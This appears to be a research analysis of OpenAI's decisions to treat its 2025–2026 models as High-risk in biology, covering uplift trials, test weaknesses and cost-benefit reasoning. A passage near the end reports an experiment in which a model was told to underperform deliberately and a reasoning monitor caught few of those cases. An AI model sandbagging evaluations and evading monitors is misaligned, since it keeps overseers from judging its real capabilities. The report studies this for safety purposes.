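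Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but did not rule it out. They largely agreed with Anthropic's decision in May to add protections without proof that Claude Opus 4 needed them. The same argument supports OpenAI's caution in July and August. It also raises doubts about OpenAI's conclusion in April that o3 was not High, which relied on tests with the same weaknesses.

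### How newer models score

By 2026 some of these tests had become too easy to be very useful. OpenAI gave four of them to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. Astra refused to answer many of the questions, so OpenAI published two scores for each test. One of these, the adjusted score, counts every refusal as a correct answer, so it is an upper limit.

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra, as scored | Astra, adjusted |
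|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI counted Astra as above the threshold on all of these except ProtocolQA. It is considering retiring the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because they may no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI still described treating Astra as High as a precaution, and wrote that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

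Astra's unadjusted score on ProtocolQA was still just below that of the median scientist in OpenAI's 2025 comparison, even though Astra is far more capable than ChatGPT agent. Models have improved so much on the other tests that this looks more like a peculiarity of ProtocolQA than a sign that they are bad at laboratory problems.

Scores in SecureBio's testing have also risen. GPT-5.5, tested in April 2026, scored 52.0% on the virology test and was the first OpenAI model to beat every human expert who had taken it. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the next flagship model set records on three of four knowledge tests and scored 68% on World-Class Biology, about 20 points above gpt-5-thinking. Astra then raised the virology record to 57.8%, not counting questions it refused.

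Higher test scores have not always meant more help in practice. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had studied whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. CAISI found no broad increase in such capabilities over the helpful-only version of GPT-5, although GPT-5.5 had scored about ten points higher than gpt-5-thinking on SecureBio's virology test. Because CAISI studied help to experts, its result doesn't show whether novices would have gained more.

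## Did ChatGPT agent help novices in a controlled test?

OpenAI gave novices written quizzes about two biological agents and found no large benefit from ChatGPT agent. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It also tested the product with its safeguards in place, so it reveals little about what the underlying model could do. Later studies found that AI models from mid-2025 greatly improved novices' answers to hard biology questions but helped them much less, if at all, in a real laboratory.

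### The abrin and anthrax quizzes

OpenAI used a vendor to recruit contractors with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), but not biology, and asked them to try to get harmful biological information. OpenAI had first checked the method with experienced red teamers who had no background in biosafety. All the participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes. They could use search engines and other resources, but no AI models, for the first quiz, and had ChatGPT agent for the second.

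Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax, a bacterial disease. Answers earned partial credit for being specific and complete.

| Quiz | Without AI | With ChatGPT agent | Difference | Effect size d, with 95% interval (author's calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.68) |
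| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points | −0.03 (−0.48 to 0.41) |

The group sizes suggest that 48 people took the anthrax quiz without AI and then the abrin quiz with the agent, while the others did the same with the quizzes swapped, and a few dropped out. If so, each row compares different people, and OpenAI does not report whether it assigned them at random. If the 48 were better at such questions, they would have raised the agent's score on abrin and the no-AI score on anthrax. Averaging the two differences cancels this effect and leaves a gain of about 2.5 points, well within the margin of error.

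Another problem is that participants always used the agent on the second quiz. They may have done better on that quiz because they had practiced, or worse because they were tired, and the design cannot separate either effect from the agent's.

### What the p-values mean

OpenAI measured the effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. It counted a d of 0.6 as a large effect, which would be about 14 percentage points on the abrin quiz.

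OpenAI did not publish the values of d, but its averages and 95% intervals are enough to estimate them if one treats the groups as independent. Dividing each margin by 1.96 and multiplying by the square root of the group size gives the standard deviation. For abrin this is about 13.5 points without the agent and 27.9 with it, or 22.7 when pooled, so

d = (50.5 − 44.7) / 22.7 ≈ 0.26

OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was larger than 0.6 and reported p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. If the true effect were exactly 0.6, about 95% of studies like this one would find a bigger difference on abrin than OpenAI did, and about 99% would on anthrax. These p-values don't show that the agent had no effect, because OpenAI did not test whether there was any effect at all.

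The study did not show a large effect, and the anthrax result is fairly good evidence against one. The abrin result is less conclusive because its interval runs from a slight negative effect to just above OpenAI's threshold for a large one.

Neither result rules out an effect. If ChatGPT agent's true effect were 0.26, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. OpenAI would have needed roughly 190 people in each group for an 80% chance.

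The test was also harder to pass than OpenAI's description suggests. OpenAI wrote that it had designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6, but showing that an effect is *greater* than 0.6 requires a much larger true effect. With groups of this size, the true effect would have to be about 1.15, or 26 points on the abrin quiz, for the test to have an 80% chance of showing this. Elsewhere in the same system card, OpenAI cited the quizzes as showing that novices could not gain "significant uplift", which is a stronger conclusion than the data support.

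### A test of the safeguards more than of the model

OpenAI listed the study among its tests of safeguards, and participants used a pre-deployment version of the product rather than the helpful-only model. Their scores may therefore have barely improved because the agent refused to help, but OpenAI did not report how often it refused. If refusals were the reason, the result is good news about the product but no evidence that the model's capability was below High.

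The quizzes also differed greatly from the misuse OpenAI was worried about. Participants had four to six minutes per answer, while OpenAI expected a real attacker to question the model for weeks or months. The participants had no background in biology, so they may have been less capable than the "novices" in the Preparedness Framework, who have a basic *relevant* technical background. The participants' written answers also don't show whether they could carry out the work.

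Average scores may hide large gains by a few people, and those people matter most. On the abrin quiz, scores were about twice as spread out with the agent as without it. This may only reflect differences between the two groups, but it would also happen if the agent helped a few people a lot and most people very little. OpenAI fairly described the quizzes as an imperfect proxy for real conditions that gave "some additional reassurance".

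### Novices in a real laboratory

A trial that matched the High threshold much more closely was already under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Massachusetts for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, with AI models and AI search summaries blocked. The other could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally filter dangerous content.

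This is close to the comparison in OpenAI's definition, since a novice in 2021 had roughly the internet without AI. Staff from several AI companies, including OpenAI, helped with the study, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it.

Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 156 hours. They got safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no scientific instruction. They had to find their own protocols and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks serve as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

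The success rates for each task come from the trial's plain-language summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
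| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks, so luck for one or two participants could have changed which group did better. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

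The AI group did better on cell culture, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 63% of the control group. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

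Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance.

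The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, a ratio of 1.32 would mean about two extra successes per hundred novices, and a ratio of 2.35 would mean about nine. OpenAI has never specified how much help is "meaningful", so even a precise estimate would not settle whether these models were High. But the trial makes it unlikely that the AI models enabled most novices to do this work.

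The trial is better evidence about OpenAI's April decision on o3 than about its summer decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Participants had o3 from the start but GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and Hong and colleagues do not mention ChatGPT agent among the models they added during the trial. On the whole, the result supports OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High. O3's strong performance on written tests had made that judgment look doubtful.

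Fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial may overstate what novices could do outside it, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, let people work on the tasks separately, and used a virus that is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. But it may also understate what they could do, because 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better or have more than eight weeks.

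### Was the problem hands-on skill or bad advice?

One possible explanation for the trial's results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that a chatbot cannot easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. The AI group also found the models less useful as the weeks went by.

SecureBio and the research organization RAND later reexamined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found another cause. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at the cloning task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces and then used the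 wrong ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 people began their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded.

That puts the success rate for the hands-on part as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had been properly prepared. The true figure may be lower, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the difference suggests that poor advice held novices back, as well as poor laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift, because they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

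Others at SecureBio doubt that inexperience ever offered much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or an AI model. But novices rarely completed the whole sequence.

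### Novices at a computer

AI made a far bigger difference when novices only had to answer questions or write code. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues did the study for SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one against another.

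Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

| Problems | Internet only | With AI | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | Non-STEM group, alternating between conditions |
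| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | Non-STEM group, alternating between conditions |
| DNA design in code | 16.7% | 77.8% | STEM group, randomly assigned |
| Long virology design exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | STEM group, randomly assigned |

Of the study's 57 participants, ten had backgrounds such as English and philosophy and took turns working with and without AI. The striking results on the written tests come from these ten. Only the other 47, who had STEM backgrounds and could program, were randomly assigned. AI helped them a great deal with DNA design but not at all with the long virology exercise. Zhang and colleagues think it didn't help there because they had given participants the key scientific paper, which left less for the models to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

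The novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But they did not get as much out of the models as they could have. They scored 27.7% on the virology test, while o3 alone had scored 43.8% when SecureBio first published the test. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice, even on tasks outside a laboratory.

The study's results also differ from those of OpenAI's quizzes, where novices gained little. Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Their participants had more time and several models to choose from, and ChatGPT agent had stronger biology safeguards than its predecessors. Any of these could explain the difference.

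The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests, based on these two trials, that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That seems right for 2025 models, although the studies differ in so many ways that the size of the gap is uncertain. For the High threshold, the computer study shows that AI gave novices knowledge they would not otherwise have found, but not that this knowledge would have enabled them to create a threat.

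### Novices writing attack plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of planning, a step between answering questions and working in a laboratory. The researchers, including some at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks using either a search engine or an unnamed pre-release model. The 139 people assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. They were probably closer to OpenAI's idea of a novice than the contractors who took its quizzes.

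Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. They found no material uplift in biology, the area with the least uplift of the four. Only the radiological plans met the standard. In 19% of the biology cases, the experts rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's, so good instruction evidently did not guarantee a better plan.

The standard was demanding, however. An improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise a plan they had already written.

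The choice of comparison matters as much as the standard. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either the company's own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. But because every participant had an AI model, the trial could show only whether one helped more than the other, not whether either would meet OpenAI's definition, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

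### Why OpenAI had no laboratory trial to rely on

Active Site's trial ended two weeks after the release of GPT-5, and the results came out the following February. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

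Righetti proposed running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests companies use for each release can be trusted. This would work only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, as OpenAI can with models that run on its own servers. He also argued that companies should build and test those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

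## Why did OpenAI treat the threshold as met without proof?

OpenAI gave a different reason for each release. It thought ChatGPT agent might already have reached the High threshold, because a series of small improvements could have added up. It treated gpt-5-thinking as High mainly to prepare for later, more capable versions. Both reasons make sense if going without needed safeguards is much worse than adding unnecessary ones. More than a year later, OpenAI still described its treatment of a far stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, as a precaution.

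### Two different reasons

In July, OpenAI wrote that recent capability gains might each look minor but could together move a model across the High threshold. It already considered its earlier models close to that threshold, and ChatGPT agent was slightly more capable than they were.

The argument addresses a real weakness in testing. A company that compares each new model only with the previous one may never see a jump large enough to count as a crossing. The Preparedness Framework is somewhat exposed to this problem. It covers incremental updates only if their capabilities increase unexpectedly and significantly. A model adapted from one that OpenAI found to be below High ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. A series of small updates could therefore cross the threshold without anyone checking for it.

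But the July argument provides no way to tell which model crosses the threshold. If capabilities keep rising, some model eventually will, and OpenAI could have used the same reasoning for o3 in April.

In August, OpenAI wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of High and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates, which might be more capable. This reason would apply even if OpenAI were sure that gpt-5-thinking was below the threshold. It is also consistent with the test results, since gpt-5-thinking had performed about as well as o3, while ChatGPT agent had shown some new ability.

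OpenAI did not explain what readiness involved, but the framework suggests one practical benefit. A new or updated release needs a fresh review only if it might reach a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks of that threshold. Once OpenAI had safeguards in place for gpt-5-thinking, it could improve the model without having to work out which update made it High.

New evidence would also have affected the two reasons differently. A convincing study showing that ChatGPT agent was far below High would have removed the July reason, but the August reason would still have largely applied after the same finding about gpt-5-thinking, as long as OpenAI still expected to release much more capable updates.

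### Where "treated as High" fits in the framework

The framework lists three possible outcomes of SAG's review: the threshold was crossed, it was not crossed, or more research is needed. Treating a model as High is not on the list, but OpenAI introduces the list with "These can include", so other decisions are possible.

None of the three options suited these models well. The framework mentions a finding of "not crossed" for cases where the automated tests stay below their preset scores, but both models had beaten human experts in virology. A finding of "crossed" would have required more confidence than OpenAI had. The remaining option was more research, but seven experts had already examined ChatGPT agent in depth, and a laboratory trial would have taken far longer than the release schedule allowed.

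According to OpenAI, SAG recommended treating ChatGPT agent as High. The framework gives this approach some support, because it commits OpenAI to allowing for the chance that a model can do more than its tests show. The framework's provision for early work on safeguards supports it less, because that provision applies when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. In July, OpenAI made the weaker claim that small steps *can* take a model across a threshold.

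OpenAI gave no probability that either model was High, and the framework has no procedure for ending precautionary treatment. It is also unclear whether treating a model as High has all the consequences of finding that it is High. For example, the framework proposes a separate report on the danger of a model causing harm on its own initiative if the model "has" High capability in any tracked category, but it doesn't specify whether a model that OpenAI only treats as High needs one.

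### What OpenAI's staff said

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the July decision more forcefully than the system card did. In a social media post quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025), he acknowledged that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards. He also wrote that in 2024 models might have provided only information that people could find by searching, but that this was no longer true.

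Barak argued that biosecurity depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills than nuclear security does, because biological materials are easier to obtain. Without safeguards, ChatGPT agent could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to an expert's. This is a good reason to worry about biology in particular, but it concerns only knowledge, one of the two barriers he named. Active Site's trial, which ended a month later, suggested that laboratory work remained difficult for novices even with AI.

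Nolan reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also said the company lacked definitive evidence. But in posts at launch, Gu described High as the level at which a model could significantly lower the barriers to misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". The framework's definition is stricter and requires that a model be able to provide meaningful help. If the possibility is enough, ChatGPT agent was High outright, and both Gu and Barak wrote that OpenAI had "classified" it that way. The press reports that overstated the decision were partly following OpenAI's own staff.

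Johannes Heidecke had explained in June why safeguards could not wait until the last minute. He told Axios that neither 99% accuracy in detecting misuse nor one failure in 100,000 would be enough. OpenAI needed "near perfection", he said, with people ready to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed. If a filter has an independent 99% chance of blocking each request, someone who makes 100 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer would not be enough to build a weapon, but OpenAI expected attackers to keep trying. A company is unlikely to build near-perfect protection in the few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

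### The argument in numbers

Barak's view can be written as a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. A company should protect a model if

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the model has reached High, B is the expected harm that the safeguards would avert if it has, and C is what they cost. The cost includes the useful answers that legitimate researchers lose as well as the money OpenAI spends.

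OpenAI has not published estimates of these quantities, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a High model without safeguards adds a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $500 million a year. If safeguards avert 80% of it, B is $400 million. If they cost $100 million a year, they are worthwhile whenever p is above 25%.

| Invented example | Harm averted if the model is High (B) | Cost (C) | Probability needed |
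|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | $400 million | $100 million | 25% |
| Attack ten times likelier | $4 billion | $100 million | 2.5% |
| Attack ten times less likely | $40 million | $100 million | Never worthwhile |
| Safeguards avert only 30% of the harm | $150 million | $100 million | 67% |

Waiting for definitive evidence, such as a 95% probability, would be right only if the safeguards cost nearly as much as the harm they would prevent. In the main example, they would have to cost $380 million a year rather than $100 million.

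The rule shows that a lack of proof is not in itself a reason to do nothing. It does not prove that OpenAI was right, because that depends heavily on how likely an attack is. Someone who thinks that the need for a laboratory and practical skill would stop almost every attacker might choose the third row, where even certainty that the model was High would not justify the safeguards. Heidecke's concern about reliability matters too, because weak safeguards raise the probability of High capability needed to justify them.

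It also makes the threshold look more important than it is. A model just below High would still help some attackers. If safeguards would avert $150 million of expected harm from such a model, they would be worth their $100 million cost even though the model was below the threshold. This strengthens the case for protecting ChatGPT agent, but also suggests that o3 might have needed more protection than the early versions of the safeguards it had.

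For the August reason, suppose gpt-5-thinking had only a 10% chance of being High, but an update six months later would raise this to 60%. In the first six months, safeguards would cost $50 million and prevent only $20 million of expected harm, a net loss of $30 million. But suppose also that if OpenAI didn't already have safeguards in place, it would take three months to notice that the updated model needed them. That delay would cause $60 million of expected harm and save $25 million on safeguards, a net loss of $35 million. Starting early would therefore be slightly better, by $5 million.

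The reason OpenAI gave in August depends less on how capable the model was than on how quickly the company could recognize and respond to a change. OpenAI had already built most of the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, so extending them to GPT-5 early probably took less work, but the company could also have responded faster if it had waited.

### Has OpenAI since found that a model crossed the threshold?

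OpenAI was still using the precautionary wording for its main models in 2026 and had extended the treatment to more of them. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, describes the first fast "Instant" model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI did the same for all three GPT-5.6 models in July, and in August it used the word "treating" again for updated versions of two of them.

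By then the evidence was stronger than in 2025. OpenAI reported that the best GPT-5.6 models scored above its preset thresholds on three of the four tests for High. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, although its judgment still had important limitations. The High threshold, however, concerns novices rather than the experts in SecureBio's finding.

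In September OpenAI concluded, in its section on biology, that GPT-6 Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". But in its summary of the findings, OpenAI wrote that it had determined that Astra "reaches" the High level. The biology section is probably the better guide, because only that section gives the reasoning.

OpenAI came closest to saying that a model had crossed the threshold with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 further trained for life science research. OpenAI wrote that the model's biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability". Even this could mean only that the model reached the preset test scores, which under the framework indicate that a model *may* have crossed the threshold.

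OpenAI did state that Astra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, after experts watched the model search for flaws in real, well-protected software without their suggestions. Researchers can test that ability directly in a sealed environment. They cannot ask novices to build a biological weapon, so they have to use harmless substitute tasks to infer whether a model would help. OpenAI may therefore never have evidence for High in biology as direct as its evidence for Critical in cybersecurity.

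OpenAI has also tested its models for Critical capability in biology, where the main concern is that a model could help an expert develop a new threat. It gave Astra four tests on predicting the results of laboratory experiments, three of them new. Where OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra, the table shows the better score.

| What the model had to predict | OpenAI's provisional threshold | Astra's best score |
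|---|---|---|
| How well altered gene-therapy viruses assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How bacterial viruses and their hosts' DNA evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra passed none of the new tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI acknowledged that the thresholds for these tests were hard to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expected to revise them.

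A failed test is reassuring only if the model did its best. In a separate experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it deliberately did worse. This is a reason to treat the biology test results with some caution, though it doesn't mean that Astra held back on those tests, where nobody had told it to. The framework calls for either test methods that overcome deliberate underperformance or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

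OpenAI seems to require more evidence before treating a model as Critical than as High. One reason may be that treating a model as Critical could mean halting its development. Under the rule above, a more burdensome response justifies waiting for a higher probability, unless the harm is correspondingly greater. OpenAI believes the harm could be that much greater, since it associates Critical capability in biology with millions of deaths.

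Astra's successors, the two GPT-6.2 models, remained at High in biology in November.

### Objections to acting without proof

One objection is that the label has become less informative. OpenAI used it in 2025 for a model that might have been slightly below the threshold, and in 2026 for models that scored far higher on most of the same tests. Someone who knows only that a model is "treated as High" can't tell whether OpenAI thinks there is a 20% or a 90% chance that it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI could reply that the label is meant to bring safeguards into force, and that the system cards include the test scores. That is a fair answer on safety, but the previous results show that the scores don't translate easily into a probability, and OpenAI could publish its own estimate without helping an attacker.

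The decision is also hard to reverse. In 2025, OpenAI did not specify what evidence would persuade it to stop treating either model as High. By September 2026, it had said that laboratory studies could change its conclusion about Astra, but not what result would be enough. OpenAI had good reason not to relax its safeguards after Active Site's trial, which used weaker models and could not rule out a substantial effect. But if each trial takes longer than the release of the next model, OpenAI will always be able to object that the trial used weaker models.

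A related worry is that caution can replace measurement. Once a company has safeguards in place, it has less reason to pay for a study that might show they are unnecessary, and little to lose by using tests that are more likely to give a High result. For example, Astra passed three of the four tests for High when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, but only two without that adjustment. The adjustment is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but it makes the result a less useful estimate of what the model can do.

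OpenAI still measures capability. It developed new tests for Critical capability and cites earlier laboratory studies in its assessment of Astra. The invented figures also suggest that precaution should make good measurement more valuable. If a model has a 50% chance of being High and its safeguards cost $100 million a year, a perfectly reliable study would have a 50% chance of showing that the safeguards are unnecessary, assuming that a model below High poses no risk. The study would save an average of $50 million a year, while Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. A real study would be less reliable and its results would soon be out of date, but it could still save much more than it cost.

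## Which GPT-5 models were covered, and why not the fast ones?

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and extended biological monitoring to its smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini. It did not mention gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions in ChatGPT, in either decision or explain why. It probably considered the fast model too weak at laboratory problem-solving to come near the threshold, but it published no such finding. It first treated a fast model as High nine months later.

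### Coverage by model

The GPT-5 system card lists six models. In the table, "not named" means that OpenAI neither included the model nor ruled it out.

| Model | Predecessor | Treated as High in biology? | Biological monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | Not named | Not named |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Not named | Not named |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | Yes | Yes |
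| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Not named | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | Not named | Not named |

gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with extra computing power, which it uses to work on a question in parallel. OpenAI treats the model as High with or without this setting. For its general safety tests, the company assumed that the ordinary version's results would carry over. It did run the biology tests on the pro version, because extra computing power can raise some scores and the model was already close to the threshold.

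gpt-5-thinking-mini has the safeguards without the label. OpenAI trained it on the same biological safety rules as the larger model, monitors all its traffic and scans its users' conversations for signs of misuse, but never wrote that it was treating it as High. One likely reason is that the small model is not far behind the large one. It scored 40.3% on a set of difficult health questions, compared with 46.2% for gpt-5-thinking, and did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking at simulated attacks on computer networks.

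Coverage is least clear for the nano version, which OpenAI made for developers, who can use it directly through the API. The card names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini together when it describes the training, monitoring, bans and API conditions, but it leaves out nano each time. The omission looks deliberate, and nano is a weak model, but OpenAI could have stated whether it was covered.

The High designation in biology almost certainly applies only to gpt-5-thinking, which is the model named in both the introduction and the account of SAG's recommendation. The biology section is less specific. There, OpenAI wrote that it was treating "this launch" as High, which could mean the whole family. OpenAI stated that the whole GPT-5 series was below High in cybersecurity, but it did not say that the rest of the family was below High in biology.

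### What can be inferred about gpt-5-main

OpenAI may have left out gpt-5-main because it succeeded GPT-4o, a model below High. The framework has an exemption for models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from one below High. But OpenAI did not disclose how it built gpt-5-main, and "successor" may describe only the model's place in the product. If gpt-5-main was a new frontier model, the framework required a full assessment of its capabilities.

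Signs of a significant rise in capability would also end the exemption. On the difficult health questions, GPT-4o scored 0% and gpt-5-main scored 25.5%. Giving health advice is different from helping with weapons, but a gain this large makes it harder to base the exemption solely on the model's predecessor.

The other possible reason is that gpt-5-main was weaker. OpenAI's discussion of its biology results is about the reasoning models, so outsiders must rely on indirect evidence, such as the health questions and a test of short factual questions answered from memory.

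| Test | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult health questions | 0% | 25.5% | 40.3% | 46.2% |
| Factual questions, no web access | 44% | 46% | 22% | 55% |

The fast model gets about twice as many facts right as gpt-5-thinking-mini but does much worse on the health questions. OpenAI monitored gpt-5-thinking-mini, which is the right choice of the two if a novice mainly needs help working out why an experiment failed, but the fast model is more useful if a novice mainly lacks facts.

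The second view fits the High threshold better, because search engines could already supply facts in 2021. Still, GPT-4o had beaten human experts on the virology test, so nobody can assume its successor would have done badly on all of OpenAI's biology tests.

### How the router affects protection

If a ChatGPT user asks a biology question that the router classifies as simple, gpt-5-main answers, and OpenAI has not publicly committed to running the biological monitoring. If the question seems hard or the user asks the model to think hard, gpt-5-thinking answers, and the monitoring covers the question, any results from outside tools, and the answer. A follow-up question may go to the other model, so the protections OpenAI has promised can change without the user noticing.

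Reaching a usage limit makes little difference to whether OpenAI monitors the model a user is on. A mini version of each model takes over at the limit, so a gpt-5-thinking user should move to gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI also monitors. A gpt-5-main user moves to gpt-5-main-mini, and OpenAI has not promised to monitor either of these main models.

OpenAI trains the router on signals such as when users switch models, which answers they prefer and how often the answers are correct, but lists no safety signal. The router may still improve safety by accident, because it sends hard questions to the monitored model, and a novice would probably gain most from a model's help on those questions. This benefit would not extend to questions that the router classifies as easy but that matter a great deal to an attacker.

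OpenAI has considered using routing as a safeguard for other subjects. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) mentions sending users to "specific safer models" as a possible response to problems with conversations about mental health and self-harm. OpenAI could do the same with biology questions, but it would first have to check every message for biology, including those to the fast model, and that check is the first stage of its monitoring.

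### Did lighter monitoring leave a gap?

The case for leaving out the fast model, gpt-5-main, is that the filters would sometimes block safe uses. OpenAI acknowledged this, having set them to catch as much dangerous material as possible. Because gpt-5-main answers most questions, extending the filters to it could have inconvenienced far more people, and the benefit would have been small if the model could not help a novice much.

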